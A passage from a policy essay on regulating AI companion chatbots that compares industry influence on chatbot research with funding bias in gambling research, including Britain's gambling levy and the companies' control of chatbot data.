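In *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), the think tank ITIF also complained that most bills lump all chatbots together, so a law meant for companions would cover ChatGPT and Claude. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) disagrees. It finds no meaningful policy distinction between AI companions and other chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design. The case reports support the Virginia report's finding, since several of the worst conversations took place on ChatGPT or Gemini.

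### Lost benefits and migration to other apps

Limits that apply to every user could take away some of the comfort lonely people get from companion chatbots, though how much depends on the limit. A ban on warmth could remove that comfort, but it would remain if the limit only banned messages that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term users from Reddit communities for people interested in AI companions, a group that does not represent all users. They rejected both prohibition and deregulation, which suggests that people who support companions need not oppose every rule. Some said that safety mechanisms had made them feel stigmatised, which shows that a safeguard's tone can harm people. A company could reduce the shock of a new limit by applying it first to new users, who have no established companion to lose.

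Users who dislike a limit may also move to an app without it. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. When Norway removed its slot machines, most players did not take up the main alternatives. Switching chatbots may be easier, because it takes a few minutes and costs little, although users attached to a particular companion may be reluctant to leave.

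A rule that covers all chatbots, like the European proposal, makes it harder for users to switch to one with looser limits, but it also restricts more harmless uses, as ITIF fears. To prevent switching while protecting beneficial uses, lawmakers could apply narrow limits to every chatbot, such as a ban on manipulative farewells, and keep the stricter limits on affection for products that people use mainly for companionship.

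Enforcement would still be difficult. Linky's terms of service specify Singapore law, and Nomi's specify Maryland law. Small companies can also have very many users, so the European exemption from monitoring could cover some of the apps that most need to be monitored. Rauh and colleagues want app stores to help protect consumers, and the KIDS Act would place duties on those stores. These measures would make unregulated apps harder for a 14-year-old to find, though a determined user could still run a companion on their own computer.

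## Who pays for the research

Lawmakers who choose between these limits rely on research, and chatbot companies carry out or help with much of it. Gambling researchers have argued for years about whether industry money biases their field. Critics of that funding mostly do not accuse anyone of making up results.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes subtle ways companies can influence research. A company can pay for sound research that draws attention away from its product, as fossil fuel companies did when they sponsored work on personal carbon footprints. It can also fund academics who already hold views that suit it, without interfering in their work. Those academics publish more and get better jobs than colleagues without funding, so their views become more common in the field.

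The standard for statistical significance also matters. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as large as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, counted results with a p-value below 0.1 as significant in a study of how Facebook benefits its users' wellbeing. Joint studies with academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard, which corrected for testing many outcomes at once. In one of them, leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant, though it would have met the wellbeing study's standard. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but a company that does so only when looking for harm will find more benefits than harms.

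A company can also choose what to publish. Suppose it tests 20 break reminders, none of which has any effect. With the usual 5% significance threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear, by chance, to reduce chatting. If the company publishes only that test, readers will be misled even though every number in the paper is true.

### The evidence for a betting slogan

Bookmakers set up the Senet Group in response to public concern about gambling and its advertising, and in 2015 the group launched the campaign "When the Fun Stops, Stop". The advertising agency that created the campaign also had gambling clients. In the original artwork, "FUN" was larger than the final "STOP". The group adjusted the sizes that June, but van Schalkwyk and colleagues note that "FUN" remained larger.

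The group then paid a market research company to survey about 2,000 adults at a time between 2015 and 2017, asking whether they recognised the campaign and whether it had prompted them to gamble more responsibly. Based on the answers, the group claimed to have helped over a third of regular gamblers control their gambling. In 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority rejected the group's claim that the campaign reduced harm.

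Nobody had to falsify anything, because many people probably did remember the slogan and believe that it had helped them. But when independent researchers measured what people actually bet, they found no credible protective effect. The industry's trade body took over the campaign in 2020 and kept it running.

### Research priorities that leave out the product

In *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom*, Bowden-Jones, Hook and colleagues (2022) called for British research to prioritise better surveys and questionnaires, trials of therapy and drugs, clinical guidelines, and work on genetics and the brain. They also wanted long-term studies of who develops a gambling problem, covering traits and experiences such as impulsivity and childhood trauma. Field and Gaskell, who want researchers to give products equal weight, complain that these priorities omit the structure of gambling products.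 Their complaint is fair, although the paper mentions targeted advertising and the growing overlap between gambling and video games.

Industry money probably doesn't explain the omission, because the network behind the paper doesn't accept any. The paper also called for a compulsory 1% levy on the industry's earnings, with an independent body such as the Medical Research Council distributing the money for research. The network's members came largely from psychiatry, psychology and neuroscience, where researchers tend to study patients.

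Independent funding does not guarantee that anyone will study products. A chatbot research programme run mainly by psychiatrists might produce many findings about which users become delusional and very few about whether chatbots' flattery contributes to the delusions.

### Comparing industry-funded and independent studies

Two studies have looked for funding bias in gambling research, and neither found any. Ladouceur, Shaffer and colleagues (2018), in *Responsible Gambling Research and Industry Funding Biases*, compared the methods of studies on responsible gambling, such as whether each study had a comparison group. They found no significant differences between industry-funded studies and others, but warned that this did not prove funding had no effect.

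The warning was justified because the study covered only 26 papers. Even if industry had funded exactly half of them, the study could have reliably detected only differences of roughly 50 percentage points or more. A third of the papers also did not disclose who funded them.

*Gambling Research and Industry Funding* (Collins, Shaffer and colleagues, 2019) describes a much larger follow-up covering 720 quantitative studies published between 2008 and 2018. According to *Treatment of harmful gambling*, a review of British research, industry-funded studies were no more likely than others to confirm or reject their hypotheses. The review also reports that industry-funded experiments more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed (a power analysis), so they may have been better than independent ones in that respect.

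Whether a study confirmed its hypothesis is a poor measure of bias. Suppose industry funds ten studies predicting that safety messages work, a government funds ten predicting that fast machines cause harm, and seven in each set confirm the prediction. The confirmation rates are identical, but the industry studies support leaving the machines alone, while the government studies support slowing them down.

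*Systems of funding for gambling research* (2020), by the Canadian research organisation GREO, similarly cautions that the two studies looked for only a few kinds of bias, and adds that the gambling industry funded the larger one. The funding is relevant, but the choice of measure would be just as weak if a charity had paid for the study.

### What the critics can show

The critics' evidence comes largely from interviews. *Fair game?* (Cassidy, 2014) reports on interviews with 109 people involved in gambling research, including 49 researchers. Forty of the researchers said that direct industry funding could be expected to influence results. One thought it would affect most research but not his own. Another saw nothing wrong with it: "The research we do has to be of some use to the industry."

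These are opinions from a non-random sample, so they show that researchers expected bias, but not how much there was. There is stronger evidence from other industries. Cassidy cites a study of reviews on passive smoking, in which the odds of concluding that it was harmless were 88 times higher for reviews with tobacco industry links. Industry funding probably biases gambling research to some extent too, but nobody has measured the effect convincingly.

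Livingstone and Adams (2016), in *Clear principles are needed for integrity in gambling research*, are more worried about the choice of topic. They argue that gambling research concentrates on counting problem gamblers and treating individuals, and pays little attention to the politics, economics and technology of gambling. Researchers would have to compare the topics of industry-funded and independent studies to find out whether industry money is responsible for this focus.

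### A test on social media research

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of all 295 papers disclosed one.

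Industry ties were especially common in research on how misinformation spreads, which often involved experiments on people sharing false headlines, and rare in research on platform dynamics. Critics would expect this pattern if companies steered attention from products to users. But in research on mental health, the topic closest to chatbot harm, the share of papers with industry ties was about average.

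The pattern does not prove that money changed anyone's topic. Companies may have funded people who were already studying misinformation, and researchers who study networks may have needed a company's help less. The definition of a tie is also broad, since a paper written with a Microsoft employee on an unrelated subject could count. But the search must have missed many ties. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which the editors had received company funding.

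The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as others, including in policy documents, perhaps because company data made them more interesting.

No published study seems to have measured funding bias in research on AI companions. Researchers could look for it by sorting papers by their authors' industry ties and by whether the papers focus on users' traits or the chatbot's design.

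### The case for working with companies

Collins and colleagues argue that critics should look for flaws in a study's evidence and reasoning instead of dismissing it because of who paid. Researchers with company ties have published unflattering results in both fields, such as Auer's on screening gamblers and OpenAI's on very heavy use of ChatGPT.

Companies also have data that nobody else has. According to a World Economic Forum article (2014), Alex Blaszczynski, one of the creators of the Reno model, received $1.2 million from clubs in New South Wales to study problem gambling. He defended the arrangement, saying researchers need access to the industry's data and to customers in its venues.

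That is a strong argument for access, but not for taking the money, and friendly relations don't guarantee access. *Fair Game* (Cassidy, Loussouarn and Pisac, 2013), the full report on the interviews, found that gambling companies refused or ignored most requests for data. Companies decided what was commercially sensitive, and often asked academics who worked for them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Some research can be done without the companies. *A scoping review of routinely collected linked data in research on gambling* found 17 studies that linked records collected for other purposes, and the gambling industry had funded none of them.

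Collins and colleagues openly report their own experiences, some of which support their critics. One of them was told to change his advice to a government committee or his organisation would lose its funding. He suggests that he may have met little other interference because nobody had asked him to do projects likely to produce very unwelcome results, or because he had turned such projects down. His example is research showing that fast machines with high prizes are much less safe when spread across many small venues than when concentrated in a few large ones. This is a question about products and availability, and comparing the quality of published studies cannot show that nobody has studied it.

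Governments interfere as well. The same paper reports that the European Commission told a researcher to gather only evidence that supported its plans to liberalise gambling. Delfabbro, King and Blaszczynski (2022) argue that government funders in Australia, New Zealand and Britain favour projects about reducing harm, which may encourage researchers to treat gambling as harmful from the start. Governments also collect gambling taxes, which gives them a reason to prefer findings that gambling is not harmful. Replacing company money with public money therefore changes the pressure on researchers without removing it.

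### Britain's gambling levy

British gambling companies used to make voluntary donations, which charities such as GambleAware passed on to researchers and treatment services. Wardle and colleagues called in 2024 for a rapid move away from industry-funded research. In April 2025 Britain replaced the donations with a compulsory levy.

The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to a ministerial statement by Murray (2025). Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency. UKRI expects to spend £20–25 million a year on gambling research until 2030. Companies have to pay the levy regardless of what the research finds, so they cannot punish a researcher by withdrawing a donation.

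Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) reports that UKRI's call for a national research centre under the new system required partners from outside universities and listed industry as one option. Campaigners protested, and UKRI revised the details seven times. It said that researchers did not have to work with gambling companies and could do so only where essential.

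Some academics also wanted a ban of at least three years on applications from people who had received GambleAware money. John McAlaney, a psychologist who studies online gambling, replied that it was hard to think of a gambling researcher who had never received any. A ban would exclude most people who know the field, but without one, they may keep asking the questions they are used to.

The questions seem to have become broader with the first grants. UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* reports 32 evidence reviews and 19 research partnerships. Some reviews cover sleep, neurodivergence and relapse, while others cover marketing restrictions and the commercial causes of harm. Newall, who studies manipulative design, leads a partnership on population-wide prevention. Sam Chamberlain, who co-wrote the 2022 priorities that left out product design, now leads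 a partnership on "structural drivers" of harm. Most of the results are still to come.

Critics of industry funding disagree about whether a levy is independent enough. Livingstone and Adams hold that the proceeds of gambling should not pay for research at all, which would rule out a levy. Cassidy recommended an earmarked tax distributed by research councils, which is close to what Britain adopted. A levy makes the research budget depend on gambling, so if the industry shrinks by a fifth, the money for studying it may shrink by a fifth too. But a levy gives researchers much less reason to please companies than a grant that a company can refuse to renew.

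### Who controls the evidence on chatbots

Chatbot research has no equivalent of the levy, and access to data differs sharply between companies and outsiders:

| Study | Who carried it out | Source of the data | Who could repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly signs of distress and attachment | OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI |
| Emotional use of ChatGPT | OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab | ChatGPT conversations and a survey | OpenAI, though outsiders could repeat the survey |
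| Emotional use of Claude | Anthropic | Claude conversations | Anthropic |
| Four-week trial of ChatGPT | A team that overlapped with the OpenAI and MIT study | 981 volunteers | Anyone able to recruit volunteers |
| Four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots | Kirk's group | 2,028 volunteers using a modified Llama model | Anyone able to recruit volunteers |
| Replika compared with word games | Guingrich and Graziano | 183 volunteers | Anyone able to recruit volunteers |
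| A year on Character.AI | Zhang's group | Surveys of users | Anyone able to recruit users |
| Posts before and after Replika | Yuan's group | Reddit posts | Anyone with access to the posts |

The companies that studied private conversations on a large scale also sell the chatbots, so they have a financial interest in the results. Their figures may still be right. OpenAI published its estimate that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, even though this was not good publicity. But outsiders cannot find out what else OpenAI looked for and did not publish.

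Joint studies solve part of the problem, because university researchers can question a company's methods and insist on publishing. But the company still chooses its partners and decides which data to share. Research grants from chatbot companies would similarly let the companies choose the topics. A company could fund excellent work on which users are most at risk without funding any on whether its chatbot should tell users it misses them.

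Above all, outsiders lack the results of companies' own product tests, which can show within weeks how a change affects hours of use, including among the heaviest users. Surveys and Reddit posts cannot replace that information.

### Comparing the remedies

Disclosing funding is the easiest remedy. It lets readers consider who paid for a study when they judge it, but only if authors comply, and it doesn't address the lack of studies that nobody carries out.

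Preregistration means publicly recording a study's hypotheses, measures and analysis before collecting the data. This would have made it harder for Meta to choose different standards for benefits and harms after seeing the results. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company can test designs in private and then preregister the one most likely to give the answer it wants. In the break-reminder example, preregistration would help only if the company had to register all 20 tests and report every result.

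A levy with independent grant-making deals better with neglected questions, if the funder asks for work on products as well as people. It could also pay for much larger trials. At £12 an hour, paying 2,028 people for 20 ten-minute conversations costs about £81,000, not counting bonuses, questionnaires and staff. Paying ten times as many people would cost about £810,000, and UKRI's *Gambling harms research grants* allow projects costing up to £2 million. A trial of that size would have a far better chance of showing whether simulated affection affects vulnerable people differently. Researchers would not need a chatbot company's permission, because some capable models are openly available.

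Researchers need companies' records as well as money to find out what happens to people who have used a particular companion for years. Livingstone and Adams, like Cassidy, want access to gambling data and venues to be a condition of a gambling licence. Chatbot companies generally don't need a licence, so lawmakers would have to create a separate duty to give researchers access.

Access to chat logs would also raise serious privacy problems. Researchers could ask users for consent, though those who agreed might not be typical, or they could have the company run their analysis and share only totals. Lawmakers could start with a less intrusive reporting rule. California will soon require companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services. A similar rule could require them to report every large test of a feature such as memory or emotional farewells, including what they measured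 and found, without releasing any conversations.
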